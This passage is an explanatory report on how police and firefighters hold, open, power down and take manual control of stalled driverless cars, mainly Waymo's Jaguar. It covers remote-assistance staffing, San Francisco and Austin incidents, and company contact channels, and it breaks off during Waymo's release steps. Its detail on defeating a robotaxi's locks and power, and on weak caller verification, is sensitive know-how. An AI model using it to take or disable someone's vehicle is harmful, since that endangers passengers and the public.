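# How police and firefighters take control of a stalled driverless car

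## How a driverless car gets stuck and who can move it

A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human driver in the car. Software steers and brakes using data from cameras and other sensors, and company staff help remotely when the software needs it. Most robotaxis in the United States belong to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. When a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine, first responders (police officers, firefighters, paramedics, and the dispatchers who support them) have no driver to wave on. They have to get the company to move the car or get into the driver's seat and move it themselves.

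Waymo has issued instructions for police and firefighters since 2018. Its first public guide covered the Chrysler Pacifica minivans it then ran and gave a 24-hour hotline, according to Government Fleet's *How Police Will Interact with Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). Engadget's *Waymo details how emergency services should deal with self-driving incidents* reported that the guide also explained how to stop the car from driving away while a rescuer broke a window. In 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless service in Phoenix. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a rival robotaxi service in San Francisco until October 2023, when California suspended its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

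In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and gave over 400,000 rides a week, by its own count in *Advice, not control* (2026). By October it had roughly 4,000 cars and gave more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Unnamed sources told the news site Semafor about the plan in that title. Competitors are much smaller, though Amazon's Zoox won federal permission in July to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

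### Why the car stops

When Waymo's software meets a confusing situation on the road, it can send a question to a person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern and the software sends a question about which lane is closed. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it finds a solution before help arrives. Sometimes it doesn't, or it still rates stopping as the safest course after it receives an answer, and the car stays where it is. The car may start moving again on its own, or it may stay there until someone comes to retrieve it.

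Engineers across the industry treat stopping as the safe fallback. It protects the passengers and people near the car, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. That happened in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, on the night of a mass shooting. A Waymo picking up a passenger nearby began a U-turn amid the confusion and stopped sideways across the road, blocking an ambulance. The ambulance found another route, and a police officer drove the Waymo into a parking garage. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on driverless-car safety, told Axios in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and that machine learning performs worst in those conditions.

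Driverless cars can cause problems outside emergencies too. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, Domonoske (2026) recalled that calling a Waymo in Los Angeles caused trouble for construction workers who were trying to get a big truck through an intersection.

Some stops are deliberate. Waymo programs its cars to stop after a collision and to stay put after a police officer pulls them over. If a crash sets off an airbag, the electric drive also shuts down, so switching the car out of self-driving mode will not get it off the road.

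### Three kinds of staff

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers its Jaguar I-PACE cars, describes three groups at the company that deal with responders. Each group handles different needs, and all three work around the clock.

Remote assistance staff answer questions that cars send. Most of this work is routine, such as checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, confirming a lane closure, or suggesting a way around an obstacle. They pass on any case that involves a first responder, so a firefighter needs to speak to someone else.

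The event response team works remotely and talks to the officer or firefighter at the car. Its members confirm that the car will stay stopped and explain how to disconnect its power or take manual control. They are the most senior remote staff, and they also handle collisions and arrange towing.

Roadside assistance workers travel to the car and can get in the driver's seat and drive it away, which neither remote team can do. But they have to get through the same traffic as everyone else, so police and fire crews often end up moving the car.

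### Why remote assistants do not drive

Waymo denies the common belief, repeated by Stumpf, that it needs "teleoperators" to steer its cars out of traffic jams. The industry distinguishes remote driving, where a distant person works the steering and brakes, from remote assistance, where that person supplies information and the software does the driving. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains on behalf of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, that the software acts on a suggestion only if and when it finds a safe way to do so.

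Waymo works the same way. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, described the process in the company's letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. A car sends a request, and the system matches it with an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene and sends back an answer, which in the hardest cases is a proposed path. The software checks the path against what the sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In a recorded case McNamara cited, a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path, and the car waited until the road was clear before moving. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request.

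One reason for this design is delay. A message between a Waymo and its staff takes a median of about 150 milliseconds each way for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. That delay is acceptable for giving advice but may be too long for driving. Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, suggests that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Another reason is security. Interiano argues that an intruder cannot drive a vehicle that accepts no steering or braking commands from outside.

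This design leaves Waymo with almost no way to force a stalled car to move. McNamara described one exception, a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road from the lane beside it. A specially trained member of event response can use the tool to prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. It would not help with a car stuck across a city street, and as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

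Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, by contrast lets its staff take direct control of a car as a last resort. They may start at no more than 2 mph and go no faster than 10 mph. Tesla told Markey that this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. That is an advantage at a fire scene if the connection holds and an operator is free. Tesla did not tell Markey how often its staff take control.

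### How many people are watching

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time, including those in event response. Each covered 43 cars on average. The assistants do not watch the cars and step in only on request, so the ratio is less alarming than it looks. The fleet has since grown by about a third, so each assistant would now cover 57 cars if the staff had stayed at 70.

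The event response team, which can release a car to a fire crew, works only from the United States. Roughly half of the remote staff work there, in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. If the people on duty are divided the same way, about 35 of them are in the United States, and the team that serves the whole country is some part of that group.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from California's Public Utilities Commission to count 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo in the state between July and September 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or some 1,760 a day. Most were presumably short, given how quickly Waymo says its assistants answer. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter, so requests for help grew at the same rate as the driving.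 Empty cars accounted for much of the additional driving.

On 3 February 2026, Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in, which was the leading finding of his office's report. Waymo said, without giving figures, that its requests for remote assistance per mile had fallen materially over time. The office also found that only Waymo employs remote assistants overseas, and that they hold local driving licences rather than American ones. Average one-way communication delays ranged from 100 milliseconds at some companies to at least 300 at others, and no federal rule sets a limit.

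The companies all told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office responded by citing a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A remote assistant had given a Waymo incorrect information, and the car then drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended. The case shows that the software does not always catch bad advice, but one case cannot show how often it fails to.

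Markey (2026) sent the report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and asked it to investigate. His office also promised a bill with standards for remote staff.

The inquiry's fourteen questions covered who the assistants are and how they communicate with the cars, but not how long a company takes to answer a police officer or hand over a car. Those times matter most to a crew blocked by a robotaxi. Once a car has stalled, the wait for someone with the authority to release it matters far more than a tenth of a second of delay in the connection.

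### What a fire crew does, in order

San Francisco has more experience of this than most cities, and its fire department has put its usual sequence on record. The account appears in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with the state on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments after a blackout in December 2025 had stalled Waymos around the city. Firefighters proceed like this:

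1. They approach the car and try to direct it with hand signals.
2. If it does not respond, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone.
3. The company's representative tries to reposition the car remotely.
4. If that fails, the company may release control to the crew, and a firefighter drives the car out of the way.

Hand signals are worth trying because Waymo designs its cars to respond to first responders' customary instructions. Remote help may not work, since Waymo's staff normally reposition a car by proposing a path to the same software that just failed to find one, and the software can reject it. Each step also takes at least one firefighter away from the emergency. The officer in Austin went straight to the QR code on the side of the car, which connected him with Waymo's specialists.

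If hand signals don't move the car, responders need Waymo's help because of how the company builds it. The Jaguar has an ordinary steering wheel, pedals and gear selector, but while the self-driving system is on, the gear selector and parking brake switch do not respond, and the start-stop button will not turn the car off. These controls work only in manual mode, when the system is off and a person can drive, and a responder must ask Waymo's staff to authorise that mode. Locking the controls presumably also keeps passengers and thieves from driving the car away. Until Waymo unlocks them, a crew can keep the car in place but cannot drive it out of the way.

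## Keeping the car from moving and getting inside it

A stalled robotaxi may start again on its own, so firefighters need to make sure it will stay put before they run hose past it or lean in to reach a passenger.

Waymo explains how to hold the Jaguar still in the guide it updated in March 2025. Its newer van, the Ojai, has a separate guide, also listed on Waymo's *First Responders* page. Lewinsky reports in *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders* that the Ojai began carrying riders on 28 May 2026 and has since opened to the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The Ojai has a steering wheel, but EVwire describes a van-like cabin with sliding doors. A crew that has learned the Jaguar should not assume that the van's indicators and cables are in the same places.

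Fire chiefs dislike having to learn each model. In Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, asked for "one standard approach across the board" to immobilising the cars, opening their doors and contacting the companies. He said a firefighter on a four-minute response is not going to look up the company and platform of the car in the road.

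### Four conditions that hold a Jaguar

The Jaguar will not drive itself while any one of these is true:

| Condition | How to check it | Can a crew bring it about without Waymo's help? |
|---|---|---|
| A door is open | Look at the doors | Yes, if a door is unlocked or the crew breaks a window |
| The car is in Park | From the driver's side, look for a "P" in the centre of the instrument display and a red "P" on the gear selector | No, the selector does not respond in self-driving mode |
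| The parking brake is on | Look for a red "Park" light on the left of the instrument display | No, the switch does not respond in self-driving mode |
| An airbag has deployed | Look into the cabin | No |

Shifting into Park also applies the parking brake, so a crew will usually find both engaged. The hazard lights flash when the parking brake is on, but they also flash when the car has only pulled over or stood still for a long time. It may still drive off in those cases, so flashing lights don't reliably show that the car will stay put.

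Leaving a door open is therefore the only way firefighters can keep the car from moving by themselves. Transport Topics reported that passengers sometimes do this by accident when they get out and forget to shut the door, and that the companies pay nearby gig workers to close it.

In 2022 and 2023, San Francisco firefighters tried this and several other ways of keeping a car in place, and they described what happened in reports to their chiefs. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, counted 55 reports of run-ins with driverless cars by 8 August 2023. Most concern Cruise, and all are older than Waymo's current guide, so we can't tell from them how Waymo's Jaguars behave today.

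One report in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023) describes an incident on the evening of 2 July 2023, as Truck 3 was backing into its station on Post Street. A Waymo that had stopped for the truck lunged forward a few feet and nearly hit a firefighter who was holding back traffic. The truck's officer knocked on the window until it rolled down and asked for a company representative. He then opened the driver's door and leaned in, partly hoping this would keep the car from moving again. The car stayed still while he and the representative talked, and drove away after he shut the door.

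Waymo also tells crews to chock the wheels by wedging a block against a tyre. The four conditions stop the software from driving but do not guarantee that the wheels are locked. A car can still roll if the transmission does not lock or the parking brake fails, particularly after a crash or on a San Francisco hill.

Chocks don't always stop a driverless car that is still trying to drive. On 20 April 2023, a Cruise car edged towards a working fire on Sacramento Street and came close to the firefighter running the supply engine. The officer had him put a chock against a front tyre, and the car stopped. Two months later, at Haight and Steiner streets, a Waymo was about to cross a charged three-inch hose. It stopped when a fire engine driver stood in front of it, but then began to creep. He banged on the window, shouted at it, and finally put a chock under the tyre. The car drove over the chock,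 made a U-turn and left.

Crews improvised other ways to keep a car from moving, none of which appears in Waymo's guide. On 31 May 2023, a Cruise car crept towards the back of an engine while firefighters waited to put their equipment away. An officer moved a device mounted where the passenger-side mirror would normally be, as crews had been taught to do. The car paused and its screens displayed a collision message. It then came within 18 inches of the engine's bumper, pulled alongside, sat there for a few minutes and drove off. Its doors stayed locked the whole time, and nobody spoke over its speaker.

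A traffic cone worked better on 28 July. Firefighters checking a truck outside Station 5 put the cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had driven up to them. A Cruise representative suggested taking it off so that staff could move the car remotely. The crew's officer refused until a Cruise employee arrived, because he did not want the car moving by itself around his crew.

### Finding passengers and opening the doors

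Firefighters cannot always tell from a distance whether a robotaxi in the road is empty. Waymo says they can look through the windows or call its hotline for first responders. Calling helps at night or when someone could be lying across the back seat, because Waymo's staff can check the cabin with its interior cameras. If a passenger is awake, the quickest way in may be to have them open a door from the inside.

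If the doors are locked and nobody inside can help, the crew has two choices:

- Ask Waymo to unlock the doors remotely, if there is time and there is no sign of smoke, fire or a heating battery.
- Break a window, if someone has to get in at once or the cabin needs air.

Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) sets the same tests. Either way, the crew should then open a door and keep at least one door open until someone has turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply.

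The test for smoke and heat is strict because a burning electric car battery gives off toxic vapours. Waymo's guide calls for full protective clothing and breathing apparatus around them. A passenger has neither, so a crew that sees smoke should not wait on the phone for someone to release a lock.

Otherwise, the crew has to judge how much time it has. Waymo does not say how many minutes firefighters should give the call before breaking the glass. It also does not say whether "immediate entry" covers an empty car heading for a fire hose. The instruction appears under the advice to open a door to stop the car from driving, so a crew could reasonably conclude that it does.

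### The broken window on Hayes Street

In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters were fighting a fire on Hayes Street, near Divisadero, when a Cruise car with no driver entered the area where they were working and approached hoses lying on the ground. They could not keep it off the hoses until they shattered one of its front windows, according to SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023), which the agency sent to the state regulator within days. California law forbids driving over a fire department's hose, and the agency warned that driving over one in use can seriously injure firefighters.

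In a report quoted by Mission Local, the firefighter who broke the window said he had yelled at the car twice to stop while "banging my fist on the hood". Mission Local dates the incident to 22 January, while SFMTA dates it to 21 January.

Cruise and SFMTA disagree about whether the car was still moving when the glass broke. *San Francisco Fire Dept. Decided They Should Smash The Window* (Templeton, 2023) reports that Cruise said its car had already stopped after trying to pull over and had done what it was supposed to do. Both sides had something at stake, since SFMTA told the story in a letter opposing Cruise's expansion across the city.

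Even if Cruise was right, firefighters had reason not to trust a stopped car. In June 2022, one of the company's cars stopped in front of charged hoses at Anza Street and Funston Avenue, then accelerated to between 10 and 15 mph and drove over them, according to the San Francisco Fire Department. On 24 January 2023, two or three days after the window was smashed, another Cruise car drove up to a sidewalk fire farther along Hayes Street and stopped on the hose. The crew could not move it. An officer reached an operator through the car's intercom, and getting the car off the hose took five more minutes.

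The case is weak evidence that breaking a window stops a car. Broken glass is not among the four conditions that keep a Jaguar from moving, but it lets a crew reach in and open the door.

### Passengers who do not wake up

Many of the passengers whom crews find in stationary robotaxis are asleep, and most are not trapped or burning. A taxi driver can shake a sleeping passenger, but a remote assistant can only talk through the speakers and watch through the cabin camera. If the passenger does not respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911.

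San Francisco first noticed these calls in December 2022, when Cruise or OnStar, General Motors' in-car assistance service, reported an unresponsive passenger three times. Dispatchers sent police and firefighters each time because the passenger might have been seriously ill. Responders found all three passengers asleep and in no need of medical help, SFMTA told the regulator in the same letter that described the Hayes Street fire.

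The number of stalled cars has since grown with the service. Austin's police and firefighters, who call them "sleepers", logged 99 in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days, Roger Patterson, a commander with Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services, told Transport Topics. Officials in Austin said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, but San Francisco would not release a count.

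If the remote assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. About 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital, which would be about three of the 99. Patterson told the city council in April 2026 that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and that the city did not want to commit so much to them. But dispatchers cannot know in advance which passengers are ill. The city does not have to send its heaviest response if the assistant can see that the passenger is breathing, so a clearer view of the cabin might save more ambulance time than any change at the scene.

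The crew's job on arrival is usually simple. In Los Angeles, an assistant tried repeatedly to rouse Ditto Kasendar, a 30-year-old interior designer, over the speakers of a Waymo after his six-minute ride home from a party, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the ride ended, firefighters opened the door and asked whether he was all right.

Crews should seldom need to break a window on these calls. The assistant who called 911 has already been in contact with the car, and Waymo's staff can unlock the doors and lower the windows remotely, so the crew can ask them to open the car while it is on the way. If the doors are still locked when the crew arrives and the passenger does not seem to be breathing, the crew is justified in breaking a window.

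### Cutting the power

If a door could swing shut or a passenger may need to be cut out of a wreck, crews disconnect the car's electricity so that nobody can accidentally let it move again.

A high-voltage battery pack under the Jaguar's floor drives the wheels. A 12-volt system powers the gear selector, the parking brake and the rear trunk latch, among other things. Its battery is under the front hood, beside converters that also supply the system with power from the high-voltage pack. Waymo adds a second, isolated 12-volt battery in the trunk for its self-driving equipment.

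Waymo tells responders to open the hood, the trunk and all the doors before cutting the 12-volt supply. They then lift off a trim panel under the hood and cut a piece out of both the battery's negative cable and the cable that connects the battery to the converters. If the second cable were left intact, the converters could keep feeding the system from the high-voltage pack. The crew covers the cut ends to keep them from sparking against metal. After that, the car will not drive itself and the doors no longer have to stay open.

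The hood release is inside the car, below the dashboard to the left of the steering wheel, so someone has to get in before anyone can cut the power. The trunk stays locked while the car is in self-driving mode, and its electrical latch stops working once the 12-volt power is gone. Firefighters who have not reached Waymo therefore cannot follow the instruction to open the trunk before cutting the power, and they will not be able to open it the normal way afterwards.

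Responders can disconnect the high-voltage battery without cutting anything. A responder lifts the rear seat from its front edge, pulls out a piece of foam, turns the key underneath anticlockwise to "off" and removes it. This separates the battery from the motors but does not drain it, so the crew still has to keep its tools away from the battery case and the orange high-voltage cables. Because the key is under the rear seat, anyone sitting or lying there has to come out first.

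Waymo presents both measures as fallbacks, for when the start-stop button does not turn the car off even in manual mode.

### A car that is safe but in the way

All of these methods hold the car where it stopped, which may be the worst place for it, but some are easier for a crew to undo than others.

An open door is the easiest method to undo, since a firefighter only has to close it. But the software cannot drive while the door is open, so Waymo's remote staff cannot get the car to creep out of the way either. If they offer to try, the crew must first shut the door and step back, giving up its only means of keeping the car still. The officer at Station 5 faced the same choice with his traffic cone and preferred to wait.

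Cutting the 12-volt supply is much harder to reverse. Without that power, nobody can shift the car out of Park or release its parking brake, even from the driver's seat and with Waymo's permission. If the car was in Park, the crew will need equipment to drag or lift it away. If it was not, nobody can put it in Park any more and it may roll, so the crew needs to chock the wheels before cutting the cables.

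The surest ways to stop the car also make it hardest to move later. That tradeoff is worth making when people are working in or under a wreck. When an undamaged car is stopped in front of a fire engine, an open door and a wheel chock give the crew most of the same safety and still let them drive the car away afterward.

Sometimes it is better not to hold the car in place. On 14 July 2023, Truck 5 of the San Francisco Fire Department arrived before dawn at an apartment building on Post Street, where fire was coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the truck could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street, and the car then drove off. If a firefighter had opened its door, the car would have stayed where it was and kept blocking the ladder. Three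 weeks later, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), speaking for the city's emergency services in *CPUC Status Conference*, told the state regulator that a fire can double in size in a minute.

Getting into the driver's seat does not solve the problem either. At 1:29 a.m. on 29 April 2023, Engine 44 went to a medical call on Tioga Road and found a man asleep in the back of a Waymo. The crew eventually woke him. He smelled of alcohol, opened the door himself, turned down medical help and left. The empty car was blocking a narrow street. A firefighter sat behind the wheel and asked the company's representative, over the car's speaker, for permission to park it out of the way. The representative refused and said a technician would have to come and move it.

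## Reaching the company by hotline, QR code or the car's own speaker

Waymo's representative turned down the firefighter on Tioga Road, but the two were already talking. Other crews have to reach the company first, and they can lose time finding the number, waiting for someone to answer, explaining which car they mean, and waiting for the company to act.

### Five ways to reach Waymo

Waymo runs a 24-hour toll-free hotline for first responders. A battalion chief down the street or a crew on its way can call before anyone reaches the car. Waymo asks callers for their name and agency, the car's number and licence plate, and whatever they know about its location. Waymo's minivans displayed the car's number on their front and rear windows in 2018, Government Fleet reported. A caller who wants a Jaguar switched to manual mode can identify it by plate, location or both.

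Rob Patrick, who joined Waymo after 30 years in law enforcement to lead its work with first responders, said at a state hearing in August 2023 that they had told him people forget the hotline number. His solution, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), was a QR code on each side of the car, just ahead of the mirror, that dials the hotline when scanned with a phone.

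The QR code suits a police officer standing next to the car with a phone in hand. It is less useful to a firefighter in heavy gloves or to anyone who cannot safely approach the car. Waymo describes it only as a way to call the hotline, so the caller may still need to read out the plate number. Some officers may not know the code is there. *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024), a bulletin from the police department in Culver City, near Los Angeles, gives the hotline number and explains the buttons inside the car but does not mention the code. It refers officers to a guidebook in the watch commander's office for more information.

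Once a door is open, a responder who has not already called in can press any of the disengage buttons on the steering wheel to start a call with Waymo's staff through the car, without a phone or a phone number. Waymo asks only hotline callers to identify the car, presumably because a call through the car already shows which one it is. The buttons best suit someone who is about to drive the car. Waymo's older minivans had a Help button within reach of the second row, which Waymo (2021) also listed as a way for police to reach its staff.

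A crew can also talk to Waymo's staff from outside the car, through its speaker and microphone or through a window that staff have lowered. San Francisco's firefighters try this right after trying hand signals. It leaves their hands free, but someone at Waymo has to be listening. The officer of Truck 3 had to knock on the glass before the window came down. A running fire pump would make it hard to talk.

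Waymo can also play recorded messages outside the car. Patrick said the company added them because responders could not tell what a car would do next. San Francisco's responders had recently told Waymo that the messages might need refining. A recording can warn firefighters that the car is about to move, but they cannot make requests through it.

The last way to reach the company is through a 911 dispatcher. Patrick said Waymo asks departments to give their dispatch centre the hotline number, so that a firefighter out in the middle of the night without a phone can have the centre call. The firefighter radios the plate and location, and the dispatcher passes them on. This works well for a simple request, such as asking Waymo to move a car off a street that ambulances need, but it is clumsy when someone at the wheel needs instructions, because every question and answer has to go through the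 dispatcher.

### What each channel saves

| Channel | Which delay it shortens | What can still hold the crew up |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | None by itself, but the call can start before anyone reaches the car | Finding the number and identifying the car |
| QR code | Finding the number | Getting to the side of the car and reading out the plate |
| Steering-wheel buttons | Finding the number and identifying the car | Getting a door open |
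| Outside speaker or lowered window | Finding the number and identifying the car | Getting the staff's attention, and noise |
| 911 dispatcher | Finding the number, if the centre has it on file | Relaying every message by radio |

Once a call has gone through, how soon Waymo's staff answer depends on how many people are on duty and how many cars are in trouble, not on the channel used. The choice of channel also doesn't speed up what happens afterwards. After an officer reached Cruise about the car parked on a hose on Hayes Street, clearing it still took five minutes.

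Crews can shorten the last wait a little by saying first whether they want the car held still or moved, since the person answering may not be able to tell from the cameras.

### Proving who is calling

Anyone walking past can scan the code on a Waymo's window, and if Waymo believes the caller, that person can end up driving the car away. Waymo therefore tells responders that its staff may ask for information to verify their identity. It does not say what information they ask for or how long the check takes. It would help officers to have a badge number ready, since Tesla asks for one at the start of the call.

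Once satisfied, the event response team can hold the car in place, unlock it or release it for the caller to drive. After a traffic stop, the officer also needs to tell the team that the car may leave. If a remote assistant answers a call from inside the car, transferring it to the event response team could make the caller wait longer.

### Tesla and Zoox

For Model Y robotaxis, Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (27 April 2026) lists a dedicated line for first responders, the company's general roadside assistance line, and a two-way speaker in the car. Callers should have their name, agency, badge or identification number, and location ready, along with the car's plate or its vehicle identification number (VIN), which is visible through the windscreen.

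When a Tesla robotaxi pulls over for police, it is supposed to lower both front windows and call Tesla's staff. It is also supposed to call them after a collision. If no call starts, a responder can touch the Support icon on the front or rear screen. If the connection fails, Tesla directs responders to its roadside assistance line, and its traffic stop instructions tell officers to call that line and ask for Robotaxi Support. Asking for another team adds a step, so departments may do better to store the dedicated number.

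Tesla also has a QR code, in the bottom left corner of the windscreen, but scanning it opens the plan instead of placing a call. An officer used to Waymo's code will expect it to connect them to a person. The plan is more than 20 pages long, but the phone numbers are on its first page.

Tesla is more specific than Waymo about how responders must prove their identity. A responder who asks to drive the car must be in uniform and ready to show a badge or official ID to a camera on the pillar between the front and rear doors. A Tesla representative checks it before handing over the controls. This is a stronger safeguard than a spoken badge number, but it could delay a plain-clothes detective, or a firefighter whose ID is under a protective coat. Tesla tells responders to first ask its staff to move the car remotely, and they don't need to show ID if that works.

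The company's second model on the road, the two-seat Cybercab, is now carrying paying passengers in Austin, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026). According to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*, responders can phone the dedicated line for a car's VIN, which helps if they cannot get close enough to read it. Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet* lists calling the same line as the first step in immobilising the car, before boxing it in and chocking the wheels.

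Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, so it cannot have Waymo's call buttons. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) directs responders to a phone number on both ends of the car and a two-way audio system on the doors. A firefighter without a phone can't scan a QR code but can read a printed number to a dispatcher over the radio.

The same button works the audio system and the doors, and its colour shows what it does. When it shows a white "HELP", pressing it calls a remote operator. When it is green, pressing it opens the doors. When it is red, the doors will not open from that side. A crew that has not learned the colours could open the doors while trying to call for help.

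Zoox's operators can also play recorded messages outside the car. Some messages ask people to come closer to the doors if they want to talk, tell them where to find the phone number, or warn them that the car is about to move. An operator who is following the scene chooses each message, so hearing one means someone at Zoox is already paying attention.

Zoox asks callers to have the car's license plate number and location ready. Its operators can open the doors, check the batteries' condition, and unlock the charging-port cover, behind which the car's documents are kept. Only Zoox staff can switch off self-driving mode, remotely or at the scene. The company warns responders not to treat passengers as its representatives.

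Some companies still have an employee close enough for responders to speak to in person. Motional (2026) tells responders in Nevada to speak first to its staff, who are in the front seat or in a car following directly behind. When Avride wrote its *First Responder Interaction Plan*, an operator was monitoring each of its cars in Dallas and Austin. The company offers a hotline and a QR code in case the operator is not there, and asks callers for the plate, the location and the reason for the call.

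### How Cruise handled contact

A Cruise manager told the California Public Utilities Commission in August 2023 that the company's cars automatically contacted remote assistance whenever they detected an emergency vehicle. An employee could then look at the scene and suggest another course before any firefighter had to find a phone number. Waymo's cars contacted a human for help only when the scene was unclear.

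Cruise counted 168,000 encounters with emergency scenes between 1 January and 18 July 2023. If each one alerted staff, that was about 840 alerts a day. The cars handled 98 to 99% of the encounters without help, and staff resolved all but 17 of the rest, by Cruise's count.

San Francisco's fire reports suggest that an automatic alert did not always lead to a conversation. In May 2023, a Cruise car crept up on a fire engine, and nobody at Cruise spoke to the crew. The crew had no way to know whether anyone at the company was watching.

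### Working out whom to call

All of this assumes that the crew knows which company runs the car. Julia Friedlander, who spoke for San Francisco at the 2023 hearing, said people reporting incidents sometimes had trouble telling the cars of two companies, Cruise and Waymo, apart. On 27 February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 interaction plans from 16 companies, several of which run trucks. Not all of these companies will operate in one city, but a state trooper could encounter vehicles from many of them.

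Texas gives first responders, and no one else, a contact sheet with the companies' emergency numbers. The sheet was incomplete when the Texas Department of Transportation described it in its *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025), because some companies had supplied only some of their details or none. The department advised cities to get the numbers before a company starts operating and pass them to their dispatch centres. This seems the easiest improvement to make, since a dispatcher with a complete list needs only the name on the side of the car to find the right hotline.

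### How long callers wait

The best-documented quick call is the one the Austin police officer made on the night of the March 2026 shooting. Axios reported that about 30 seconds after scanning the QR code, he had reached Waymo and was in the front seat. He still had to get the car out of self-driving mode.

Things went more slowly a few streets away that night, where firefighters found four or five Waymos backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe streets with ambulances queuing behind them. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief, told a council meeting on 29 April that police and firefighters had tried hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff, according to The Austin Chronicle. Council member Paige Ellis called that a poor use of police and paramedics' time in an emergency.

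Much of that delay came before the call. Hand signals are easy to try, but if a second crew member is free, that person could call while the first is still waving. Identifying several cars at once also takes longer, because the caller has to read out each plate or describe a location that covers them all.

Austin officials have said that getting connected to Waymo took up to three minutes. The officer's 30-second call fits within that range, but one quick call doesn't show how often connections are slow. A fire that doubles every minute, the rate given by the San Francisco fire chief, would grow eightfold in three minutes. When many cars stalled at once in the December 2025 blackout, one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

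Emergency officials took their complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in a recorded meeting in spring 2026, which WIRED reported on that April in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. In July the regulator wrote to the companies about cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. It gave them until the end of the month to explain how they would fix this, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Fixing these driving faults would spare some crews from having to call the company, but it would not help those who still have to call.

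Waymo did not send anyone to Austin's council meeting. It said in a statement that safety meant "taking responsibility and always improving based on what we learn", as quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). It told The Austin Chronicle that it had answered all questions about the night and its emergency protocols, and had given city and state officials a confidential account that included planned improvements to its emergency response. In neither statement did Waymo say how long responders wait for an answer. Because the account is confidential, the public cannot check whether the planned improvements include shorter waits.

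Older complaints about waiting often measure something other than how quickly the company answered the phone. San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the California Public Utilities Commission in 2023 that crews had had to "babysit" driverless cars for 30 minutes at a time. Her figure covers the whole time a car was at the scene, including any wait for someone to collect it.

California now requires companies to respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Neither the state nor the companies appear to have published figures on how often companies meet this limit. Such figures would be more useful if they gave separate times for each part of the call, because a crew whose call is answered in ten seconds may still spend two minutes establishing which car is in its way.

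## Switching the car to manual mode and driving it away

Getting through to the company only starts the handover. Waymo's staff still have to unlock the Jaguar's controls before a firefighter can drive it.

*Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, describes training the company's event response team to authorise "law enforcement" to put a car in manual mode. Waymo's Jaguar guide extends this to "emergency responders", a term that also covers firefighters and paramedics. Waymo does not list the grounds on which its staff may refuse, and the firefighter on Tioga Road could not overrule the representative who turned him down.

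### Releasing a Jaguar

Waymo spreads the instructions over several pages of its Jaguar guide. In working order, they come to this:

1. Ask for manual mode. The responder gives a name, identifies the car if calling the hotline, and asks the representative to authorise manual mode.
2. Show proof of identity if the representative wants it, and follow any other instructions.
3. Keep a door open until the release has worked.
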